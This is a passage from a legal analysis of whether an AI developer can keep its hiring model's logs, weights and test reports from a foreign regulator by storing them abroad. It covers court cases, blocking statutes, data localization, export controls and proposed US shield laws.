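Telegram goes further by keeping data and keys in different countries, so that it relies on the law of several countries at once. According to its undated *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, separate legal entities control the data centers for cloud chats, which users can open on any device, and Telegram splits the keys into parts. The company says this structure is why it has disclosed "0 bytes" of user data to third parties, including governments.

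Telegram's cloud chats don't have end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' own devices hold the keys, and Telegram acknowledges in its FAQ that data without it are "theoretically accessible". The cryptography blog post *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) notes that end-to-end encryption is off for the vast majority of Telegram conversations. A user who logs in on a new phone sees old cloud chats immediately, so Telegram's own systems must combine the data and the keys in normal use. Splitting the keys doesn't stop the people who run Telegram from reading the data, and a court can issue an order to them.

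Governments have had mixed results in getting encryption keys and user data from Telegram. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered the app blocked for refusing to hand over its keys (Meyer, 2018, *A Russian Court Just Ordered the Immediate Blocking of the Telegram Encrypted Messaging App*). Android Police cites a *Der Spiegel* report that Telegram had given German federal police data on suspects in terrorism and child abuse cases, which contradicts Telegram's claim to have disclosed "0 bytes" of user data.

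Telegram's disclosures of user data rose sharply after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. The company then widened its disclosure policy from terrorism to crime in general, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms It Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops*. 404 Media later reported that Telegram met 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the whole year, affecting 2,253 users. Worldwide, it handed over data on 22,777 users in the first quarter of 2025, up from 5,826 a year earlier, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Telegram's growing mountain of data requests*.

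Telegram did not move any servers to answer the American requests. The requests were for phone numbers and internet addresses, which the company could evidently look up however it had stored its encryption keys. They do not show whether any court could make Telegram reassemble the keys and hand over the chats themselves.

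## Storage abroad and the test of control

A developer that keeps its files in country C could argue that no order from B can reach them:

1. B's officials may enforce B's law only inside B.
2. The files are in C.
3. To get the files, B's officials would have to enforce B's law in C.
4. So B has no lawful way to get them.

The first two steps are correct in the test case. The third would be correct if B's inspectors had to search for the files themselves, because they would have to go where the files are. But B can also order the developer to copy the files and deliver them in B, so its inspectors do not have to travel. Canadian lawyers call this a production order. It is addressed to a person and, under a rule called the control test, covers whatever that person possesses or controls, wherever it is.

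The British Columbia Court of Appeal dealt with the argument at length in *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell*, excerpted in Revue de droit criminel's *Une ordonnance de communication n'a aucun effet extraterritorial* (2018). Police wanted a user's posting records from Craigslist, a classified advertising site based in California with no office in the province. The judges agreed that no Canadian court could send officers into Craigslist's California offices. But the Criminal Code lets a court order a person to produce documents in their possession or control, without specifying where the documents must be. "The question is one of control, not where the control is exercised," the court held. It also doubted that Parliament meant police powers to depend on where a business had found cheap storage.

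A better version of the developer's argument, which the judges credited to the legal scholar Robert Currie, is that a production order is a search by proxy. On this view, the court compels a private company to look through records in California on Canada's behalf, so Canada is enforcing its law there even though no Canadian officer has left the country. The judges rejected this argument too, but it is hard to dismiss when the company has nobody in Canada, because every act of compliance then takes place abroad.

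The court avoided that difficulty by finding that Craigslist was present in British Columbia. The site matched local buyers with local sellers and earned money from them, which made it "virtually present", and the judges thought it artificial to distinguish this from physical presence. The judges accepted that such an order might be difficult to enforce, but said a judge should weigh that when deciding whether to issue it.

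The recipient of an order must be within the court's reach and must control the files, and moving a server to C changes neither condition.

### Microsoft's data center in Dublin

Microsoft nearly established the opposite rule in the United States. In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored only in Dublin.

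The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) explains how they got there. Microsoft's system assigned each mailbox to a data center based on the country the user entered when signing up, without checking the answer. Once it had copied a mailbox to Dublin, it deleted nearly everything about the account from its American servers. Microsoft did this partly for speed, so it wouldn't count as arbitrage under the definition above.

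Microsoft also acknowledged that staff at some of its American offices could use a database program to collect emails from any of its servers worldwide. Under the control test, that should have been enough to require Microsoft to produce the emails, as the government argued. It cited the case against Marc Rich's Swiss company, in which the same appeals court had upheld a subpoena for documents abroad. The magistrate judge agreed, reasoning that a warrant served on an email provider works like a subpoena because no agent enters the provider's building. The district court affirmed his ruling and held Microsoft in contempt, which Microsoft had agreed to so that it could appeal.

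In July 2016 the appeals court reversed, based on its reading of the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute under which the government had obtained the warrant. Congress had used the word "warrant", and warrants traditionally do not reach beyond the border. American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in a law meant to protect users' privacy. The court did not reject the control test for subpoenas.

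This meant that a suspect in New York could in principle have put a mailbox beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland, since Microsoft took users at their word about where they lived.

The ruling didn't bind courts elsewhere in the country. In Pennsylvania, Google relied on it to resist two warrants for the accounts of four American citizens in fraud investigations. Sánchez (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*, upheld an order that Google produce the data it had chosen to store abroad.

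The Supreme Court agreed to hear Microsoft's case but never decided the question. On 23 March 2018, while the case was pending, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The government obtained a new warrant under the act for the same emails. On 17 April, in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the Court declared the case moot, meaning nothing was left to decide, and vacated the appeals court's judgment.

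The rule that Congress added, now section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States.

The section applies only to those two kinds of provider and to information about their customers. A company that stores users' conversations with a chatbot may well qualify, and its logs would then be covered. A test report on a hiring model is not a customer's communication or record, and neither are the model's weights. American investigators would use an ordinary subpoena to get the report or the weights, and the *Marc Rich* rule on documents abroad has applied to subpoenas since 1983.

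Microsoft, a third party with no stake in the drug case, resisted for four years and four months before it lost on the legal question. A developer under investigation for its own conduct would gain a good deal from a delay that long, even if it expected to lose.

European governments noticed the change in the law. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that no such disclosure had ever happened. According to Osler's *La souveraineté des données au vu du CLOUD Act*, cloud companies very rarely disclose business customers' content stored outside the United States. That might reassure an ordinary customer, but it offers little reassurance to a company already under American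 investigation.

### OVHcloud

The Microsoft dispute concerned an American court and an American company. The case of OVHcloud, a French cloud company with data centers on four continents, is harder because a Canadian court went beyond the local subsidiary and asserted authority over the parent in France.

On 19 April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order in a national security investigation. The order named OVH Groupe SA, the parent in Roubaix, and Hébergement OVH Inc., its subsidiary in Montreal. The police wanted subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, the UK and Australia. They did not ask for the content of any communications.

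The companies asked the Ontario Court of Justice to revoke the order. The subsidiary said it did not have the data. The parent said it did not operate in Canada and that French law barred it from giving the data to a foreign authority except through treaty channels. France's economy ministry supported the parent, warning in two letters that direct disclosure would be illegal, and in February 2025 the justice ministry promised to speed up a formal request, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. OVHcloud had already preserved the data so that they would be ready.

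On 25 September 2025 Justice Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. In *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands, lists the five questions she had to decide.

| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the Canadian subsidiary possess or control the data? | Yes, because it had helped police with foreign data before and could have the data preserved |
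| Did the court have jurisdiction over the French parent? | Yes, because the parent was virtually present in Canada |
| Did French law protect the data from disclosure? | The law applied, but there was no real risk of prosecution |
| Did the police have to use the treaty procedure? | No, they could choose either route |
| Should the court revoke or change the order anyway? | No, national security outweighed respect for French law |

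The judge took the idea of virtual presence from *Brecknell*. OVHcloud had data centers in Canada, and its website presented the group as one global business, so she treated the parent as sufficiently connected to Canada.

Fraser thinks that *Brecknell* was wrong and that it doesn't fit these facts. Craigslist had told the police that it would comply with a Canadian order. It never appeared in court, and until the appeal the judges heard only from the police and prosecutors. In a later Alberta case that followed *Brecknell*, Facebook had already handed over the data. But OVHcloud's parent refused to accept Canadian jurisdiction. This difference seems to merit some weight, because courts had developed the rule only in cases where the companies were willing to comply.

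The Quebec Superior Court had also allowed such an order, for a Snapchat user's data that were stored in California and could not be accessed from Canada, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*. So the Ontario decision was not an outlier in Canada.

Fraser also objects to the finding that the subsidiary controlled the data. The evidence included an earlier investigation in which the subsidiary had supplied information about an internet address in Germany, but the foreign affiliate had cooperated voluntarily then. Fraser compares this to borrowing a tool from your parents for a friend, which doesn't mean that you control the tool. He adds that a Quebec ruling against TD Bank, which the judge cited, concerned the opposite relationship. There, a Canadian parent had to produce the records of a foreign subsidiary that it could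 instruct, whereas a subsidiary can't instruct its parent.

He is probably right, and heise online reports from the court documents that the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data. But this may matter less than it appears, because the order also named the parent, which undoubtedly had the data. If the court had jurisdiction over the parent, it did not need to find that the subsidiary controlled the data.

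The dispute therefore comes down to jurisdiction over the parent. Fraser's main argument is that Canadian statutes don't apply abroad unless Parliament clearly says so. The Criminal Code provides only that production orders have effect throughout Canada. Bill C-22, introduced since then, offers some support for his reading. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, describes a provision in the bill that would let courts authorize police to request subscriber and transmission data directly from foreign platforms. Parliament would have less need for this provision if courts could already order those platforms to produce the data. But legislators often write a power into law after courts have recognized it, to remove doubt.

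OVHcloud applied to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for judicial review in October 2025 and asked it to suspend the order, which required disclosure by October 27. Its lawyers argued that courts should avoid ordering citizens of a friendly state to commit a crime at home, especially when a treaty offers another way to get the evidence.

In *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, Lachaud, a member of the National Assembly, asked the French government what it would do to protect the company. The government replied in March 2026 that it does not comment on pending foreign proceedings, but said that French law applies to foreign authorities' requests for data on servers located in France. France thus still treats the servers' location as important, though the Canadian court disregarded it.

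On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian prosecutors had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. The companies say they will contest the charges on the ground that each subsidiary is legally independent.

Fraser had argued that an order differs from a request only if the court can try the recipient for ignoring it. The charges will test whether Canada can do that to a French company. Canada has an advantage here that it would not have over Craigslist, because the OVHcloud group has two data centers in the country and is therefore physically present there, whatever a court decides about virtual presence.

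### The ChatGPT logs

OVHcloud held records about someone else's suspected wrongdoing, whereas OpenAI was the defendant in the dispute over ChatGPT's logs, as the developer in the test case would be.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in New York in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper wanted OpenAI's chat logs so that it could look for conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even those that a privacy law required it to delete.

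As first issued, this order had no exception for European users, who have a legal right to have their personal data erased. OpenAI objected that the order undermined users' privacy but complied while challenging it. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September.

Two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected mainly on grounds of privacy, relevance and burden. It could not plausibly deny that it controlled the logs, because it ran the service and decided when to delete them.

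The May order covered European users' conversations even though OpenAI used an Irish subsidiary for their data. The American court had jurisdiction over the American company, and that company could stop the deletion. The case is encouraging for B's regulator because the court could have the logs preserved at once and leave arguments about disclosure for later. A hiring system's logs might otherwise disappear after six months.

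The regulator would still need as much leverage over the developer as the New York court had over OpenAI. OpenAI had strong reason to obey because its headquarters, most of its staff and a great deal of its money are in the United States. B has no such leverage over a developer registered in A.

### Who controls a file

Once the place of storage no longer matters, a developer that wants to keep evidence from a regulator has to give up control of it, or at least appear to. To decide who has control, some American courts ask whether the recipient of a demand has a legal right to obtain the document, while others ask whether it could get the document in practice.

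**A subsidiary without access.** Suppose the developer in the test case opens a sales company in B with five employees, none of whom has a login for the servers in C. B's regulator orders the sales company to produce the logs. Under a legal-right test the regulator would probably fail, because the company can only ask its parent for them. Under a practical test it might succeed if, for example, the sales staff routinely obtain log extracts when an employer disputes a score. A careful developer would prohibit this, and Fraser expects foreign companies' Canadian subsidiaries to become less helpful to police for the same reason.

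The regulator would do better to address the order to the parent, which chose the arrangement and can undo it in minutes. That would require a rule such as the one in *Brecknell*, or a statute like the AI Act that places duties directly on foreign providers. The sales company would then be useful because it is in B, where the regulator can fine it.

**A customer who holds the only keys.** A cloud provider may store files its customer has encrypted with keys the provider has never had. The provider controls the encrypted files and must produce them, but nobody can read them without the keys. This arrangement protects the customer against orders served on the provider, but not against an order served on the customer.

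The developer in the test case would be the customer. If it encrypted its decision records, stored them with a provider in C and kept the keys in A, B's regulator could skip the provider and order the developer to produce readable copies. Splitting the keys among several companies, as Telegram does, wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would still have to combine them to read its own records. The developer would be unable to read the logs only if the employers in B held the keys to their own logs, and the regulator could then turn to the employers.

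If the developer stores the hiring model's weights with a company in C that it does not own, it still has control because it can ask for the file back. To give up control, it would have to sell the weights outright, with no right to recover them.

B's regulator would want to see the contract. Suppose the developer spent $20 million on training, sold the weights for $1,000 and kept an option to buy them back at the same price. The buyer would own the model in name, but the developer could take it back at any time. The regulator would also want to know who pays for the storage and who can order the file to be deleted or updated.

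A genuine sale might take the weights out of the developer's control, and a genuine transfer of the logs could also help the developer, since the AI Act's log duties depend on control. But the model still has to score applicants for employers in B, and whoever runs it needs a copy of the weights. If the developer runs it, the developer has the weights again. If the buyer runs it, the buyer is now doing business in B, and the regulator can try to address an order to the buyer instead.

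Old decision records don't have this problem, because the software can score people without them. The developer could hand its pre-launch test reports to a company in C, keep no copies and give up any right to get them back. That would be the most effective version of the arrangement, but it would have serious drawbacks for the developer. Both the developer and the regulator would lose access to the records, including any that showed the developer had tested the model properly, and the developer would have to explain why it gave away its own test results.

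## Laws that forbid disclosure or fix data in place

The law of country C might put files stored there out of B's reach, though moving them there is not enough by itself. Suppose C makes it a crime to give evidence to foreign authorities without its government's permission. The developer could still copy its logs to B within minutes, but C could prosecute it for doing so, and B could fine it for refusing.

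Lawyers call a law like C's a blocking statute. It protects the developer only if B's regulator or courts defer to it, or if the developer has more to fear from C than from B.

### Blocking laws in France, China and the EU

France passed its blocking statute in 1968 and widened it in 1980, largely in reaction to American litigants' demands for documents from French companies. The statute forbids anyone to request, search for or pass on economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. An individual faces up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €18,000, and a company faces a fine of up to €90,000.

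The only well-known conviction came in 2007, when France's highest ordinary court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information from a company director for use in an American lawsuit. Because the statute is rarely enforced, foreign judges tend to discount the risk of prosecution, as the Ontario judge did in OVHcloud's case. In 2022 France tried to make the statute more credible by having companies report foreign demands to an office in the economy ministry. The office has a month to tell them whether the statute applies, and they can show its opinion to the foreign judge.

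Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company that violates the ban can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can lose its license. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect two months later, applies the same ban to personal information. The maximum fine under that law is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

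Article 36 suits a developer that wants to resist a foreign regulator, because it applies to data based on where they are stored. A developer with a data center in China could bring its logs under the ban by storing them there. But Chinese officials can approve disclosures, so the developer would depend on their continued goodwill. Those officials have resisted foreign regulators before, and for years refused to let American inspectors examine the work of Chinese audit firms.

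The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is milder. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the Union where that access would conflict with EU or national law. A provider may obey a foreign order that rests on a treaty. Without a treaty, it may obey only if the order is specific and gives reasons, and if a foreign court can review the provider's objections and take account of the interests that EU law protects. Even then, it must hand over as little data as possible.

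| Law | Information covered | Who must obey | Files it could protect if C were there |
|---|---|---|---|
| French blocking statute | Economic and technical information meant as foreign evidence | Anyone | Weights, logs and decision records |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | Organizations and individuals in China | Weights, logs and decision records |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in China | Companies that handle it | Logs containing applicants' CVs |
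| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data held in the EU | Cloud providers | Files stored with an outside provider |

The Data Act would give the developer in the test case little protection, since B can address its order to the developer instead of the cloud company.

### The comity test in American courts

A court that faces such a conflict must decide how much respect, or comity, to give the other state's law. American courts have the most experience with comity, and their leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987).

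A light aircraft had crashed in Iowa in 1980, and the injured people sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to request documents through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts gather evidence for another's, and that the blocking statute forbade any other route. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. The judge should instead weigh the circumstances, and the Court pointed to five factors:

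- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or disclosure those of the other state

Several appeals courts also consider the hardship the company would face and whether it has acted in good faith. The good-faith test goes back to *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), in which a Swiss company could not produce its bank's records because Swiss authorities had prohibited it. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have dismissed the company's case, because the company had tried hard to comply. But the American government alleged that the company had "deliberately courted legal impediments", and the Court said that this, if true, would have a vital bearing on the matter. That allegation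 describes jurisdictional arbitrage almost exactly, so proof of a company's motive can be useful to a regulator.

Results under the test have varied. In 2011 two judges in the same Manhattan courthouse heard similar requests for Chinese bank records about sellers of counterfeit goods. One told Tiffany to seek the records through the Hague Convention first, and the other ordered Bank of China to produce them directly in Gucci's case.

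In later disputes over Chinese law, the companies have mostly lost. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day on each of three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. One of the banks had no branch in the United States. The lower court had accepted that disclosure would breach Chinese law, but found that the American interest in cutting off North Korea's funding outweighed China's interest in enforcing that law.

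*Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022) concerned the newer privacy law. A California court had ordered Syntronic, which Cadence accused of software piracy, to bring 24 computers from China to the United States for inspection. Syntronic said that the law required its employees' consent. The magistrate judge noted that the law does not require consent when a company needs to meet its legal obligations, and decided that these could include obligations under American court orders. On that reading, the law did not conflict with the order. Chinese officials would probably read their law differently.

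The relative size of the fines also gives a company reason to comply with the court that wants the evidence. An American contempt fine of $50,000 a day would exceed the French maximum for a company in about two days, and the 5 million yuan fine under Article 36 in about two weeks. Only the larger Chinese privacy fine, which would take several months to exceed, or the loss of a business in China would give a company much reason to keep refusing the court.

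B's courts need not copy the American test, but the developer would do badly under it. A pre-launch report containing the 0.6 ratio is important evidence, and B can request it by name instead of demanding every email. The engineers wrote the report in A, and its only connection with C is that the developer put it there. C therefore has a weak interest in keeping it secret, and the developer's hardship looks self-inflicted. B's argument would be weaker if the developer really operated in C and had created its records there.

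### Data localization

Data localization is a legal duty to keep certain data, or a copy, inside a country. It gives the host government access to the data, and it can make access harder for everyone else.

In April 2018, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to start storing their data on Indian payments only in India, because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access". The bank's later guidance allowed processing abroad if the company deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back to India within about a day. Companies could also share the data with a foreign regulator if necessary, but only with the bank's approval. The rule therefore also gave India control over foreign regulators' access to the data, much as a blocking statute would.

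The bank enforced the rule in 2021 by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new domestic customers in India, though existing customers could keep using their cards. It lifted each ban once the company showed that it had complied, after about six months for Diners Club, eleven for Mastercard and almost sixteen for American Express.

B could do the same. If it required employers to use only hiring systems that keep their logs, or a copy of them, in B, its regulator would still have the logs even if the developer kept its servers in C. This works well for logs because a system produces them automatically in a fixed format. It would be much harder to define which internal emails a company has to copy.

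Data localization laws fail when a company would rather lose the market than comply. Since September 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russia. LinkedIn did not comply, and after a Moscow court ruled against it, Russia blocked the site in November 2016 but still didn't get the data.

Apple complied with Chinese law in February 2018 by moving Chinese users' iCloud data to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a partner owned by a provincial government. It also began storing the encryption keys in China. American law generally forbids American providers from giving the contents of customers' accounts directly to foreign governments. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had dealt with this by making the partner the legal owner of the data, so that Chinese officials could request it from the partner instead. Apple said it kept control of the keys.

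A developer could use Apple's technique against B by having a local partner in C own the logs, if C's law required or tolerated this. The developer could then tell B that it was only obeying C's localization law. B's regulator should check whether that law forbids keeping copies outside C.

### TikTok's European data

All of this depends on the regulator knowing where the data are. For more than three years, Ireland's Data Protection Commission relied on TikTok's incorrect account of where it kept European users' data.

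TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, told Europeans that it stored their data in the United States and Singapore. In 2023 it began Project Clover, a €12 billion program to move the data to servers in Europe under the supervision of an outside security firm. The Irish regulator, which is the EU's lead regulator for TikTok, had opened an inquiry into transfers to China in September 2021. TikTok acknowledged that staff in China could open some European data remotely, but maintained throughout the inquiry that it did not store those data on servers in China.

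In April 2025 TikTok told the regulator that this was incorrect. In February it had discovered that some European data, which it described as limited, had been on Chinese servers. TikTok said it had since deleted the data.

On 2 May 2025 the regulator announced that it had fined TikTok €530 million. Of this, €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for a privacy policy that did not tell users until December 2022 that staff in China could see their data. Opening a file in China counted as a transfer, wherever the server was, so TikTok had to show that the data was protected there to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. It had not done so, although its own assessment had identified Chinese counter-espionage and anti-terrorism laws that departed from EU standards.

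The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok said that it would appeal and that Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data. In July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry, into the data on the Chinese servers.

As far as anyone has shown, TikTok did not put the data there to frustrate Ireland, so this was not arbitrage. If anything, it suggests that a large company may not know where all its copies are. B's regulator should therefore check the developer's statement that the logs are in C. It should also ask who can open the files and from where, because that helps show who controls them.

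### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that holds another country's data under the second country's law. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg after the two governments signed a treaty in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state registers there so that its government can keep working after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and Luxembourg's courts cannot order a search or seizure of the equipment. The governments wrote a special treaty because the general law on diplomatic missions was not designed to cover server rooms.

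Gulf states want to offer something similar to businesses. Bahrain has had a law since 2018 that subjects foreign customers' data in its data centers to the law of the customer's home country. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, describes three types of hub:

- **Private hubs** would be for a foreign government's own use, and come closest to Estonia's.
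- **Extended hubs** would let an operator run a data center under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- **Virtual hubs** would let a provider in Saudi Arabia host customers' content under the law of a foreign state on an approved list.

A private developer could not use Estonia's model on its own, because the protection belongs to a state and comes from a treaty. It could use the last two Saudi types, but they would help it little against B. If it put its files in a virtual hub in C under the law of A, its home country, C's police and courts would have less power over the files and A's would have more. B's regulator would be in about the same position as if the files had never left A. The arrangement would help if the developer could choose the law of a state with a strict blocking statute, but the protection would then come from the statute, not the hub.

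A developer could get much stronger protection if a government owned its records and claimed sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts usually can't act against another state's property. This is realistic for a state-owned AI company, but a private developer would have to hand its test results to a government, which could then use them as it liked.

### Export controls on weights

The developer's home country may also forbid it to send weights abroad. Under American export rules, a company may need a license to send controlled technology to another country, or to release it to a foreigner inside the United States, known as a deemed export.

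The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The department never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds it while tightening controls on chips. The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

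In the meantime, Commerce had used its existing powers on the developer Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government was concerned about a reported way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models had the same capability.

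Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license. The legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet exports anything, since the user receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The argument for control is that a user can send a model many questions and train a rival on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this a weak basis for control because the deemed export rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

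The weights are a much easier case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Harvard essay likewise concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release.

Commerce first relaxed the order for approved partners and for foreign staff (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The legal question therefore remains open, although at least one customer had sued a week earlier.

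These controls make one form of arbitrage harder, because an American developer could not lawfully move controlled weights to C without a license. But they could also help the developer resist a regulator in B. If the European Commission's evaluators asked for controlled weights, the developer could reply that it needed the US government's permission to share them, and it would not have had to move anything.

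Even tests through an API might conflict with American export rules. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these rules already cover some of what models write, such as technical data on weapons, and that the company running the model is probably the exporter. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four leading American developers all produced information that would likely fall under the arms export rules in at least one category. A European evaluator who checks a model for dangerous knowledge is trying to elicit this kind of answer. Just Security also recommends that laboratories log how staff use internal models, whereas the Commission can make a provider switch off logging of evaluators. A developer could find it difficult to satisfy both the American and European authorities.

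The Trump administration has drawn up a framework for frontier models but had not published it by October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The export rules exempt widely published software, so they don't restrict weights that a developer has already published. They are also unlikely to cover the hiring model in the test case, which scores CVs and poses no obvious military risk. The developer could more plausibly cite the export rules as an excuse if it had built the tool by fine-tuning a controlled frontier model.

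### American shield bills

Some American legislators want to go further and protect companies from foreign regulators by statute. Their main proposal is the GRANITE Act, which Representative Michael Rulli introduced in the House on 27 August 2026. It grew out of a dispute between Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, and 4chan, an American message board. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for refusing to provide a risk assessment, and later fined it a further £520,000. 4chan's lawyer helped devise the bill. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) sets out its text.

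The bill would bar American courts from recognizing or enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that enforces a "foreign censorship law". A company that received such a demand could also sue the foreign regulator in the United States for a declaration that the demand is unenforceable. The regulator could not claim sovereign immunity, but it would not owe damages.

Whether this would protect an AI developer's records depends on the definition of a censorship law. A law qualifies if it restricts expression, targets it for its content or speaker, or "compels disclosure that would reasonably chill" it. It must also conflict with the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. Byrne, an advocate, reads "expression" as including the development of AI models, but a court might well doubt that a demand for hiring logs in a sex discrimination case chills anyone's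 speech. A company would have a stronger case against a duty to write a risk assessment, because it could argue that the law forces it to speak.

Byrne says that Ofcom sent at least 197 notices to the United States between February 2025 and April 2026, and that only four recipients, all of them his clients, publicly refused. He infers that the other 193 apparently obeyed. Some may have quietly ignored the notices or negotiated, but the figures suggest that many companies comply with orders that would be hard to enforce. A shield law might make them more willing to refuse even if it changed little in court, because Byrne describes it as confirming what American judges already do.

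The bill would most help companies with no assets or staff abroad. Byrne acknowledges that companies with data centers, bank accounts or staff in a regulating country would have to consider withdrawing from it to benefit fully. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, makes the same point about the big social media companies, whose European subsidiaries the EU could still pursue.

States also have bills. Wyoming's House passed one 46 to 12 on 23 February 2026, but the Senate did not take it up, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026). A draft for 2027, the Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026), deals more directly with evidence. It covers foreign subpoenas and would stop state officials from carrying out treaty requests for evidence, but only where protected expression is a substantial factor in the foreign case. R Street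 Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* notes that treaties and the federal government's power over foreign affairs limit what any state can do.

None of the bills is law. Byrne (2026), in *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker*, lists the federal bill as referred to the House Judiciary Committee, West Virginia's as dead, and a New Hampshire version as filed in September. Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, was still arguing for the federal bill on 18 November. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

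## Choosing the regulator, or having no local presence

If the developer in the test case has an office in B, B's regulator has somebody to serve with an order and something to seize. In the European Union, the location of an office can also determine which country's regulator may act, so a company can influence who supervises it.

### Establishment and the one-stop shop

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, a company has an establishment in a territory if it carries out real activity there through stable arrangements, whatever their legal form. The threshold is low. In the 2015 *Weltimmo* case, decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's top court indicated that a Slovak company could be established in Hungary through one representative, a bank account and a letter box there.

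But registering a subsidiary isn't always enough. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that incorporation creates a legal entity, while establishment depends on what that entity does.

A company with an establishment in the Union can use a procedure called the one-stop shop, which spares it from dealing with a separate authority in every member state:

1. The company's use of personal data must be cross-border. This covers a company with offices in several member states, and also one with a single office whose activities substantially affect people in more than one state.
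2. The data protection authority where the company has its main or only establishment becomes the lead authority (Article 56).
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object (Article 60).
4. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding decision.
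5. The lead authority then issues the final decision.

The other authorities can still handle purely local cases, and under Article 66 they can take urgent provisional measures for up to three months.

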